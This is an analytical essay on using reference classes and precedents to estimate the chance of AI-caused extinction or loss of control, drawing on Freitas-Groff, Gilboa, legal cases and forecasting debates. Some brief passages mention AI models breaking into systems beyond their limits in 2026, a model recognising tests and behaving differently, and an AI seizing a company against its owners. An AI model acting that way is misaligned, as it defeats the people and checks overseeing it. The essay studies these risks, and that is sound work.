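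He concludes that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. This range covers different ways of combining and interpreting the classes, but some single estimates fall outside it, the highest being 67%.

### Which species count?

In the species class, the estimated rate depends heavily on which species are included. About half of all species of megafauna, or large animals, died out soon after modern humans arrived. If humans are the only member of the class, the rate at which a newly capable species drives others extinct is 50%. But there are eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never wiped out another species. Averaging over all eight gives 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%, and averaging over all 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

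| Members of the class | Calculation | Extinction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% ÷ 1 | 50% |
| Great apes | 50% ÷ 8 | 6.25% |
| Primates | 50% ÷ 450 | 0.11% |

Which row to use depends on what made humans dangerous. Someone who thinks it was human-like general intelligence will use the first row. If tool use and a large frontal lobe are enough, the other great apes belong in the class too, and perhaps the other primates.

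A good reason to include the other apes is that picking humans because they caused extinctions means choosing cases by their outcome, as with the class of Flint the dachshund and the dogs that died young. But humans also differ from other apes in ways we can recognise without looking at extinctions, such as language and knowledge that builds up over generations. AI systems share much of this because they learn from human writing. The third row is much harder to defend, because it treats a marmoset as being as good a precedent for superhuman AI as a human. Freitas-Groff also points out that the exceptional case is probably the most intelligent species, so the threat from a superintelligent AI could be even greater than the one humans posed to other animals.

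Forecasters must also decide which victims to count. If they use all mammals instead of megafauna, the rate for humans falls from 50% to a projected 16% over the next hundred years. People are large animals that breed slowly, like the megafauna, but there are billions of us, spread across every continent.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested counting other human species instead, since they competed with us for the same resources. Freitas-Groff replied that of roughly 18 such species, perhaps one had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, or about 6%. He thought climate change better explained most of the other extinctions, and he did not count species that disappeared by interbreeding. He found the evidence too unclear to include as a class of its own, but he gave the species class more weight because the result looked similar to his species estimates.

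One of his comparisons doesn't require weights. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. He treats this as a historical analogy for the worry that AI will become powerful very quickly. But the animals in Africa had also lived alongside early humans for far longer, so the difference could be due to their familiarity with humans as much as to the speed of human arrival elsewhere.

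### What counts as one case?

The answer changes again if we count the same animals by genus, a group of closely related species. Humans wiped out 67% of megafauna genera. Dividing that by the four great ape genera gives an average of 16.8% per genus, almost three times the figure for a great ape species.

The same thing happens with inventions. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that might have seemed capable of causing extinction, and started from the equivalent of half an extinction and half a survival. With no extinctions among n inventions, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). Grouping the inventions into broad categories gives an n of about 9 and a fifty-year estimate of 5%. Counting them one by one gives an n of about 81 and an estimate of 0.6%.

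He also asks how high the risk per invention could have been without making our survival very surprising. With nine categories, the answer is about 40%, which would have left us about a 1% chance of surviving all nine (0.6⁹). The record of past inventions is good evidence against near-certain doom, but much weaker evidence against a risk of 10% per invention, which would have left us a 39% chance.

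Estimates for the known threats are sensitive to method too. Freitas-Groff combines estimates such as the rate of large asteroid impacts with a projection of deaths from biological attacks, and gets a mean of 0.005% over fifty years. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* instead uses wars, famines and other disasters that killed at least 1% of the world's people. It finds that a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common, so disasters killing 10% of people happen roughly once in five centuries. If that pattern held up to 100%, the chance of extinction over fifty years would be about 1%, nearly two hundred times Freitas-Groff's mean. There is little reason to trust the pattern that far, because no disaster in the record comes close to killing everyone, but Freitas-Groff's projection for biological attacks has the same weakness.

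He also had to account for speed by deciding how to count time. A new species has almost no effect on its neighbours in its first fifty years, so if calendar years are what matter, the estimate for AI is close to zero. But AI may do as much thinking in fifty years as humanity did over its whole history, in which case the full human record applies. For control of resources, he weighted the two views equally, which cut the mean for the species class from 12% to 6%.

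### Two ways to average

Freitas-Groff's combined estimate of the probability of extinction within fifty years is 3.75% with an arithmetic mean of the classes and 0.032% with a geometric mean of the same classes, more than a hundred times lower.

For example, suppose one class suggests a 10% chance of extinction and another suggests 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher number, while both numbers influence the geometric mean equally.

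The arithmetic mean seems better if the classes are rival answers to what AI is a case of. If AI is equally likely to belong to the 10% class or the 0.001% class, the overall chance is about 5%, which is the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean makes more sense when several people have tried to measure the same quantity and each may be off by some factor. Freitas-Groff's classes look more like rival answers, so I would use the arithmetic mean, 3.75%, to summarize his weights.

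The geometric mean is also sensitive to very small numbers, and it is zero if any estimate is zero, so he replaces zeros with the next smallest estimate. One of his sixteen yearly estimates for known threats is the chance that the vacuum of space collapses, at 10^−660. With equal weights, it alone would lower the geometric mean by about forty orders of magnitude. He treats it as zero in his summary, so he replaces it with a larger estimate.

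Opinions raise the same problem. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

### How much would AI control?

For control of resources, Freitas-Groff's range is 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. The 26% is a geometric mean for the first fifty years, and it is probably a mistake. His geometric mean is 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% with no time limit, so if the 26% were right, AI would have to take a quarter of everything within fifty years and later give most of it back. The species class also has a geometric mean of 0.014%, and if that class has at least as much weight as each of the others, the combined figure can't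 exceed about 5%. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 2.6% falls between the ten-year figure and the one with no time limit.

The 16% averages quite different things, including the share of land that humans use, the share of people who are citizens of a state (99.9%), and the chance that a major invention transforms the world, so it isn't the chance that people lose control either. In the forum discussion, Freitas-Groff explained that he reads the 5% to 60% as how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do, and people could still be directing those systems. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future.

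He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and permanent disempowerment, to lie between his two sets of figures. That range is wide and covers most of the disagreement among forecasters.

### What the exercise can and cannot do

A 90% chance of extinction is higher than every estimate in the collection, so no weighted mixture can produce it. A forecaster who holds that view needs an argument that AI will go beyond the precedents. A one-in-a-million chance is lower than the arithmetic mean of every class, including asteroids and the other known threats, so it also needs an argument from outside the record. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI does not depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and says his own final probabilities are higher than these starting points.

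The mixture can't narrow the range much further. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI extinction has no good reference class. It says that for car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which is good enough for an insurance company. The top of Freitas-Groff's range for extinction is about 1,700 times the bottom.

Some of this uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed on the data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a single probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions and outcome are clear. Freitas-Groff is clear about the time horizon and extinction, but unclear about control.

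His AI data are old. The number of AI companies comes from a 2022 report, and the forecast of how much work AI could automate starts from a 2017 McKinsey study, which he adjusted with a Goldman Sachs report from April 2023. His list of AI incidents included at most a few dozen that involved deaths. He fitted several statistical curves to them and extended the curves to eight billion deaths, though none fitted well. From the same data, one curve puts the yearly chance of that many deaths at zero and another at 0.002%. A method that counts deaths would also miss the Claude models' break-ins of 2026, although those are better evidence than most accidents of whether AI agents respect limits.

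Expectations about timing have also changed since he used Cotra's forecasts of when developers would have enough computing power for superhuman AI. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier again.

Yet new AI data would hardly change the combined extinction figure, because most of the weight is on animals and on threats such as asteroids. Even the forecasts of computing power matter mainly for the ten-year results, since he assumes that fifty years is long enough for AI to match all of humanity's past thinking. This is a serious weakness, because almost everything researchers have learned about AI since 2023 would affect the forecast only if somebody changed the weights in response.

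### Later estimates

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have mostly combined opinions rather than classes of past cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says there are no historical precedents, or even close analogies, from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and instead examines how large a chance society should accept in return for faster economic growth. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* matches past cases to thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong, but such matches show only that something can happen and don't establish how often it does.

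*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how a selection of language models answered the same question that AI researchers answered in 2023. These models have learned from much of the same writing, so their answers provide far less evidence than the same number of independent answers. Researchers can also ask a language model to build a mixture. A prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tells the model to estimate a probability for several reference classes and average them, "weighted by how informative they are". This leaves the hard part, deciding what makes a class informative, to the model.

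The closest later exercise is by the blogger Liam Robins, who combined a chain of arguments with an outside view. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) took eleven claims that, if true, would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as that AI won't try to take over, and put a probability on most of them. In the 2026 sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins gives the earlier results as 37.5% from the arguments alone and 3.38% after several discounts, one of which came from a reference class of past predictions that the world was about to end.

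Robins now rejects that class, because most such prophets knew little about the science they invoked. Robins instead considers cases in which leading experts warned that innovations in their own field might cause extinction, and can think of only one besides AI, nuclear weapons. This second class is too small to give a useful base rate, so the new estimate doesn't use one.

Robins takes a weighted average of two forecasts. The updated arguments give 42.22%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight, so the result is 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

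Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. Using the previous year's 80% instead would have given about 9%. Keeping the 60% but taking a geometric mean of the odds, as Freitas-Groff describes doing for his own geometric means, would have given about 5%.

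## Can data tell us which features matter?

Freitas-Groff and Robins both set their weights by judgement. When there are many past cases, forecasters can do better by finding which weights would have predicted the known outcomes. For example, a hospital with thousands of records can learn how much a patient's age affects the outcome of an operation without relying on a surgeon's opinion.

### Hiding one case at a time

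Gilboa and colleagues explain how to do this. The forecaster picks a trial weight for each feature and uses the weights to measure how far apart two patients are:

distance = √(Σ w(j)·(x(j) − x′(j))²).

Here w(j) is the weight on feature j, and x(j) and x′(j) are the two patients' values for it. The similarity between the patients is e^(−distance). The forecaster hides one patient's outcome, predicts it with the similarity-weighted average of all the other patients' outcomes, and squares the error. After doing this for every patient, they add up the squared errors. They repeat this with other weights, keep the set with the smallest total, and use it for the new patient.

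Suppose four past patients, two young and two old, had the operation, and one patient in each age group is left-handed. The operation worked for both young patients and failed for both old ones.

| Weight on age | Weight on handedness | Forecast for a young patient from the other three | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% | 1.56 |
| 25 | 0 | 99% | less than 0.01 |
| 0 | 25 | 1% | 3.95 |

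The forecaster would keep the second set of weights. Gilboa and colleagues call the resulting probabilities objective in a limited sense. A statistician has to choose the general method, but the weights don't depend on any doctor's opinion.

Gilboa and colleagues admit that learning the weights conflicts with the pooling axiom, which was their reason for taking a weighted average. The axiom holds only if the weights stay the same as cases accumulate. Suppose Mary, who was choosing whether to have an operation, has a rare heart condition. Each of her two doctors has records of eleven patients. In each set, the operation worked for six of the ten patients without the condition and failed for the one who had it.

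If each doctor learns a weight for the condition from their own records, the best weight makes it nearly irrelevant, and both forecasts are 53%. If the doctors combine their records, there are two patients with the condition, and each correctly predicts the other's failure. The best weight now makes the condition almost the only thing that matters, and Mary's forecast falls below 1%. Both doctors thought the operation would probably work, but together they think it will almost certainly fail. This violates the axiom, though it isn't foolish, because only the combined records could show that the condition might matter. (Two failures are still a poor reason to be so certain.)

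Gilboa and colleagues suggest changing the weights only occasionally and treating them as fixed in between, which they call a rather awkward solution. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) point out in *Learning What is Similar* that when weights are learned this way, a single precedent can change how people weigh all the earlier cases, as well as the event's observed frequency. If an AI system took over a company against its owners' wishes, forecasters would add one case to the record and would probably also change their minds about which older cases had been good guides.

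### Choosing a class in court

Lawyers also have to choose reference classes, and opposing lawyers have reason to choose different ones. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer will want to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their risk is low. The company's lawyer will point out that she smokes and compare her with other smokers. A jury could easily reject a class of women who like sushi and drive red cars, but intuition doesn't help it choose between these two classes, because both are plausible.

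The courts faced a real version of this problem with Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the judgement that ended the dispute, describes how the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, tried to estimate the amount. A government expert had the weights of the heroin found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers, which averaged 432.1 grams. He had a computer pick seven of these loads at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded there was a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams in total on the seven trips.

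Other experts doubted that the earlier trips were like the last one. One put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, the number Shonubi had swallowed, and concluded that smugglers need practice to carry so much. Weinstein also asked his fellow judges whether smugglers with heavier loads are more likely to be caught. If they are, the 117 loads tend to be heavier than a typical smuggler's, much as a list of conquests overstates how often invaders win.

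Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months in prison. The appeals court threw this out because the statistics concerned what 117 other people had done. It allowed punishment only for the last load, which it put at 427.4 grams (Buchholz's figure of 427.7 seems to be a slip). Yet even that amount was an estimate from a sample. A chemist had weighed the heroin in four balloons chosen at random and multiplied the average by 103. Shonubi's lawyers hadn't objected to this. Balloons that one man swallowed for one flight are also much more alike than smugglers who used the same airport.

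Cheng thinks statisticians already have a method for choosing between classes. Suppose we plot students' grades against the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the relationship, while a very wobbly curve may follow the accidents of these particular students and do badly with new ones. Statisticians call the second mistake overfitting. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the wobbly curve. Statisticians have formulas that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity, and Cheng proposes using them to compare classes. A well-known one is the Akaike information criterion,

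AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities estimated from the data and L is the probability the model gives to what actually happened. A lower score is better.

Suppose we have twelve invented precedents, six of which involved an agent. People lost control in four of those six, but in only one of the other six. Should a forecaster use a single base rate for all twelve, or separate rates for those with and without an agent?

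| Cases | Losses with an agent | Losses without | AIC, one rate | AIC, two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve precedents | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 18.3 | 17.0 |
| The same, with one outcome judged differently | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| A hundred times as many cases as in the second row | 400 of 600 | 200 of 600 | 1,665.6 | 1,531.6 |

In the first row, two rates are better than one, so the forecast for an AI agent is 67%. But one outcome may be open to dispute, and if we count it as a loss, a single rate is better and the forecast falls to 50%. With 1,200 cases, one disputed outcome would not change the choice between one rate and two.

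Cheng doesn't claim that the formulas can find the single best class, which may be impossible. A court only has to decide which side's proposal is better. Two forecasters who disagree about AI could also compare their proposals this way, but they would need enough cases to score them on.

The formulas also assume that people chose the candidate models fairly. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* argues that the formulas can't correct for overfitting when people design models after seeing the data, or include many candidates without a good reason. Both problems affect precedents for AI. For example, everyone who proposed agency or a capability gap as a test already knew how the conquest of Mexico ended.

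### Which features are relevant?

Franklin (2010), replying to Cheng in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, proposes a simpler way to choose a class. Like Salmon, he would use only the features that make a difference to the outcome, and where data are plentiful he would find them by measuring correlations. He would also drop features that repeat information others already provide. In a database of houses, for example, the number of bedrooms may add little once we know the floor area. With enough precedents, we could find out in the same way whether copying and speed should count as one feature or two. Merging them earlier changed which precedents passed, and we could not tell from the table whether merging them was right.

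Franklin also doubts that simplicity is what makes a model predict well. Some complicated models do very well as long as their predictions change smoothly between similar cases. He recommends checking a model by leaving out one data point and seeing how well the rest predict it, which is the test Gilboa and colleagues use.

But the class that shares every relevant feature may be empty. Franklin borrows an old example about Jones, a Texan philosopher. In the example, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, but we have no figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin says that nobody has solved how to combine such statistics, and that any combination would be unreliable when they conflict this badly. The lawyers may have to argue whether being a Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth. People who argue whether AI's agency matters more than its dependence on electricity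 are in the same position.

### Thirty-two kinds of case

If each of the five features is either present or absent, there are 32 (2⁵) possible profiles. A dozen precedents leave at least 20 of them without a case. Estimating a rate near 50% for one profile to within about ten percentage points (one standard error) takes about 25 cases, so doing this for all 32 would take about 800. Allowing "partly" as a third answer raises the number of profiles to 243, of which the eight rows of the earlier table fill only eight.

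If a forecaster assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are, they have to estimate only five effects instead of 32 rates. By an old rule of thumb in medical statistics, this would still take about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each effect, or about 50 cases in which people lost control. The assumption is also doubtful here, because agency may matter a great deal when the capability gap is large and hardly at all when it isn't.

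The twelve precedents also provide less information than twelve independent cases would, because they influenced one another. If the correlation between the outcomes of any two were 0.3, then by the standard formula the twelve would contain as much information about the base rate as 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 2.8, independent cases.

Adding features makes it easier to find a chance pattern and mistake it for a real one. Suppose someone lists fifty features that have no connection with the outcome and that each precedent is equally likely to have or lack. On average, about two of these features will match the outcomes in at least ten of the twelve cases or be the opposite in at least ten. The chance that at least one will do so is about 86%.

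Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, prove a general version of this. When there are few features, many independent cases and a stable relationship between features and outcome, people who learn weights from the same cases will almost certainly end up with similar forecasts. Their example is boiling water, which anyone can repeat and which depends on only a few things, such as temperature and air pressure. But when there are enough features relative to cases, different sets of features will almost certainly each fit the past about as well as possible, and combining the sets won't be worth the added complexity. Their example is predicting whether a revolution will succeed. Historians can't run more revolutions to get more cases, and they can always think of another economic or military factor.

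Two forecasters could therefore apply Gilboa and colleagues' procedure correctly to the same history and reach opposite conclusions about AI, if one found that agency explains the record and the other found that speed does. Neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

### Many predictions or one

Disagreements like this are easier to settle when people make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission within twelve weeks. Both match the true rates for every group that anyone has checked, but they often differ by more than five percentage points for the same patient. The hospital can take all the patients for whom the first model gives a much higher figure and count how many were readmitted. The true share can't be close to both models' averages, so at least one model is wrong about that group.

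Statisticians can then correct the faulty model, which lowers its squared error, and look for another group on which the two models' predictions differ. Squared error can't fall below zero, so no large differences will remain after a limited number of corrections. Getting the predictions to within five points of each other for 95% of patients takes roughly tens of thousands of records, which a large hospital system would have.

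If one forecaster puts the chance of losing control to AI at 5% and another puts it at 60%, they disagree about only one case. If people keep control, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 95% and the second 40%. This favours the first by a factor of only about 2.4, so the second could reasonably say we were lucky. If people lose control, the evidence will favour the second by a factor of twelve, but it will be too late to use it.

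Even more powerful software needs many cases. Buchholz argues that in some settings with very large datasets, deep neural networks can use a very large number of features without overfitting, which would let them consider an individual in great detail and still make reliable predictions. He doesn't claim this for small datasets. A network trained on twelve precedents could probably memorise them all, and nobody would know whether it had learned anything that applied to a thirteenth.

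### How well do similar cases predict?

Forecasts based on similar cases did well in tests that Lovallo and colleagues ran on film revenues and private-equity investments. Films suit the method partly because a studio usually finds out within months whether a forecast was right.

Conflicts are closer to what AI forecasters care about. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* criticizes the usual forecasts and credits only two openly published methods with beating guesswork. One is structured analogies, which Green and Armstrong found to be right 46% of the time. According to *Structured analogies in forecasting*, an earlier version of their paper, accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

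That is encouraging, but it comes from a subgroup, and experts who can recall several similar conflicts may simply know more about conflicts. People alive today have direct experience of negotiating arms treaties and running AI systems, but not of the conquest of Mexico or the arrival of modern humans. If the result also held for AI, it would favour arms treaties and existing AI systems as precedents when the person making the comparison had done that work.

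Role-playing, in which people act out the parties to a conflict, may work at least as well as structured analogies. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports that structured analogies reduced forecasting errors by 39% when experts could think of at least two analogies, and that role-playing reduced them by 47%. The figures come from different studies, so the gap may mean little. Role-playing is also limited for AI, since nobody can convincingly play a party much more capable than they are.

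### Does success with films carry over to AI?

Weights learned from past cases can fail when a feature that was the same in all of them changes. Pixar's *Onward* opened in American cinemas on 6 March 2020. A forecaster could have used the records of every recent animated film to estimate weights for budget, genre and season. But within two weeks Covid had closed most American cinemas, and *Onward* took only about $140 million worldwide, compared with about $800 million for *Coco*, Pixar's previous original story. The forecaster could not have learned from those records how much it matters whether cinemas are open, because they had been open for all the other films.

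In Gilboa and colleagues' procedure, too, a feature that has the same value in every past case adds nothing to the distance between any two of them. Every weight on it gives the same total error, so the forecaster has no way to choose one. In the version that Argenziano and Gilboa use, the feature also has no effect on the forecast for the new case, because it reduces every past case's similarity to that case by the same factor.

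Hanson's growth series can't show how much the human brain mattered, because every worker in it had one. Likewise, apart from today's AI systems, none of the minds in the precedents could be copied as a file, so those precedents can't show how much copying matters. Weights learned from precedents are likely to be most useful when AI differs from the precedents only in ways that the precedents also differ from each other.

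For narrower questions, researchers can create the cases they need. Anthropic did this when it replayed parts of its models' break-ins with added clues. In such experiments, unlike in studies of revolutions, researchers can change one feature, keep the rest the same and run the test again. The experiments can show which features affect how present systems treat limits, but not whether the same features would matter in a system that could win.

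Studying past forecasts instead of past catastrophes may also provide more cases. Hanson suggested this in the comments on a LessWrong post by taw (2009), *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. He wanted someone to collect past disputed topics, record the features of each and who now seems to have been right, and test statistically which rules of thumb held up. There have been far more disputed predictions than conquests, so such a study could have hundreds of cases. It could test, for example, whether warnings from a field's own experts come true more often than warnings from outsiders.

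Somebody would still have to decide who had been right. In the same discussion, taw listed nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet after a nuclear war, among the predictions that scientists had got badly wrong. One reader was puzzled by this and another asked for the research showing that it was wrong, but there has been no nuclear war to settle the question.

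## Do the criteria settle the disagreement or move it?

Forecasters have too few precedents to learn from data which features matter, so they must rely on a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree about that theory. Someone who expects AI systems to seek power will look for precedents that involve agents. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy as earlier machines did will look for technologies that people had decades to get used to. Both can apply their criteria correctly and still disagree as much as before. The regress objection is that a forecaster justifies a probability by citing precedents, the precedents by citing shared features, and the features by appealing to the theory that was in dispute at the start.

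*Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 LessWrong post by a superforecaster, states the objection as "Reference classes depend on models of the world." One example is how long Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, will live. He was in his late thirties, and life expectancy for North Korean men was 68. His father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. A political scientist might prefer dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, a class that contains only Kim. Each choice reflects a belief about whether illness, heredity or a coup is most likely to kill him. Even the family's record is hard to interpret, because assassins poisoned Kim's half-brother in his forties, and his death is better evidence about politics than about heredity.

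The objection isn't decisive, because two people can agree that a feature matters without sharing a whole theory. Two surgeons may disagree about whether an operation will help a patient and still agree that her age matters and her handedness doesn't. The objection's force therefore depends on how much the forecasters' theories have in common, which researchers can investigate. In this respect, the regress differs from the extrapolator's circle, which would be a problem even for a single investigator with no one to disagree with.

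The regress can also end. *The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 post on LessWrong, argues that people stop arguing over reference classes once someone can explain the cases. Its example is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a government rewards schools for test scores, schools find ways to raise the scores without teaching better. Someone who knew only a list of such failures might expect a central bank to fail too when it sets interest rates to influence national output. But the school target failed because schools could manipulate the numbers that decided their reward, whereas the manager of a shoe factory has no reason to falsify sales figures to shift a whole country's output. Once we know why targets fail, we no longer need to argue about whether central banks belong on the list.

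### Should forecasters do without comparisons?

Nobody has an explanation of that quality for loss of control to AI, and some people conclude that forecasters should rely much less on comparisons. Matthew Barnett thinks people choose analogies for the image they evoke. In one podcast, Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an animal that may be charming when small but could tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett sees no strong reason to compare AI to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. A reader defended the chimpanzee comparison as a warning to people who assume that an AI will turn out well if its developers treat it well. Barnett agreed that the comparison shows how an AI could turn out badly, but he thinks it gives no reason to expect this.

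He would rather people argued directly about how AI systems work. He says anyone who wants a base rate should search for every relevant member of a class, including those that don't fit the pattern. That is good advice, but it doesn't escape the regress. Suppose the class is animals that people raise at home. Dogs kill roughly 40 people a year in the United States, which has more than 80 million pet dogs, so the average dog's yearly risk of killing someone is about one in two million. Pet chimpanzees are so rare that including them would hardly change the figure. A search limited to adult chimpanzees would give a far higher rate. Both searches could be complete, and neither would show whether AI is more like a dog or a chimpanzee.

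Dogs are safer than chimpanzees partly because people have bred them for tameness for thousands of years, while a chimpanzee's owner controls only its upbringing. AI developers have power closer to a breeder's, because training shapes all of a model's dispositions, so the golden retriever is the better comparison on this point. But breeders and developers can select only for behaviour they observe, and a model, unlike a puppy, might recognise a test and behave differently afterwards.

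Barnett's expectation that AI will grow up inside human society also depends on a comparison. He called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and another reader objected that this was reasoning by analogy too. Extrapolating requires choosing which trend to extend and assuming that the future will resemble the part of the past that was measured. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an early example. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a general law of accelerating progress from the rate at which coal output was doubling. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Coal was a sensible trend to choose in 1904. Barnett could reply that he offered his picture to show readers what he expects, and said it wasn't an argument. But direct arguments also rely on past evidence. For example, the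 claim that competition will push firms to automate is persuasive because firms have behaved that way before.

Kokotajlo would drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" because people now use the first for almost anything. He has heard it applied to counting similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several models, correcting for one's own bias, deferring to a survey and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. People have called Cotra's model of when AI will arrive both an outside view and an inside view. Experiments support the use of reference classes for some kinds of task, and Kokotajlo thinks people treat that evidence as support for untested methods that go by the same name. He likes reference classes, and wants people to name the one they use and explain why it is the best available.

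Yudkowsky replied with a rule for telling a reference class from an analogy. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is using an analogy. We can apply this rule to the table of eight precedents by counting one point for a "yes" and half a point for a "partly". On average, two precedents differ by 2.3 points across the five features. An advanced AI that had the first four features and still needed people would also differ from them by 2.3 points on average, which is a tie. One that no longer needed people would differ by 2.8 points, so the precedents would be only analogies for that system. Choosing other features could change these results. Clearer terms help by making the choice of reference class easier to see, but forecasters still have to make that choice.

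Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability, which are past cases, a theory, or somebody's judgement. Asteroids are unusual among extinction threats because the first two work together. People have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. For AI, they argue, only judgement is left. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

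They also show why we cannot use a good track record to decide whom to believe. If two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, that one will badly overstate every one-in-a-million risk. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. So no record of ordinary predictions could show whether 1% or one in a million is the right figure for AI.

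Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as research, but they object to governments using such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on publishing the weights of AI models, because a state should be able to explain its reasons to the people affected. This objection is strong against a bare figure like 10% but weaker against an argument from features. If a government restricts a model because testers found that it could break into hospital computers, citizens can check that reason, and it doesn't depend on a probability of extinction. A government that does nothing is also making a judgement, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that in a liberal democracy those who want to restrict people's freedom have to make the case.

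Freitas-Groff thinks people give up on reference classes too easily. He grants that two sides can keep proposing rival classes, which he finds "informative but not all that damning." In his view, some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of answers suggests a reasonable range. It also shows which class a forecaster has to defend to reach a high or a low number. For a high number, that class is the effect of humans on other animals. This last benefit seems the most secure, because the range depends on which classes he included, but even people who reject all his weights can use his table to find out where they disagree.

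### Are features easier to check than forecasts?

Gilboa and colleagues addressed a version of the regress objection to their own work. A critic could say that weighting cases by similarity only replaces the question "Which probability should we use?" with "Which similarity should we use?" They agreed but called the change progress, because a statistician can estimate from past data which similarities matter. However, they made this claim for medical operations, not for wars, and the arrival of advanced AI is at least as hard a case as a war.

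Moving the disagreement to features could still help for another reason. A doctor can see how old a patient is before she knows whether an operation will work. Even without a large set of past cases to learn from, arguing about the features of AI is an improvement if people can check them more easily than they can forecast a catastrophe. The five features differ a great deal in how easily people can check them.

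| Feature | What people can check now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | Operators can copy a model exactly, and chip supply limits how many copies run | Whether the copies would cooperate |
| Dependence on human cooperation | Which jobs in mining, chipmaking and power supply still need people | How soon machines could do them |
| Speed | How fast models run and, roughly, how fast they improve | Whether institutions could respond in time |
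| Capability gap | Performance on particular tasks, such as hacking | Which abilities would decide a struggle |
| Agency | Whether a system pursues a task for many hours | Whether it would resist correction if it could win |

The two features at the bottom of the table are the hardest to check, and people use them most often to decide whether a precedent counts. The criteria therefore bring real progress on replicability and dependence on people, less on speed, and little on the features that divide forecasters most.

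A forecaster who says that AI is like electricity because it depends on people could mean that AI needs people now, that it will still need them when it is much more capable, or that needing people is what keeps a technology under control. Anyone can confirm the first claim by visiting a data centre. No measurement taken today can establish the other two, although evidence about robots bears on how long the dependence will last. The parties mostly agree about the present, so measuring it is unlikely to settle their argument.

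### What divides forecasters?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The institute recruited 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

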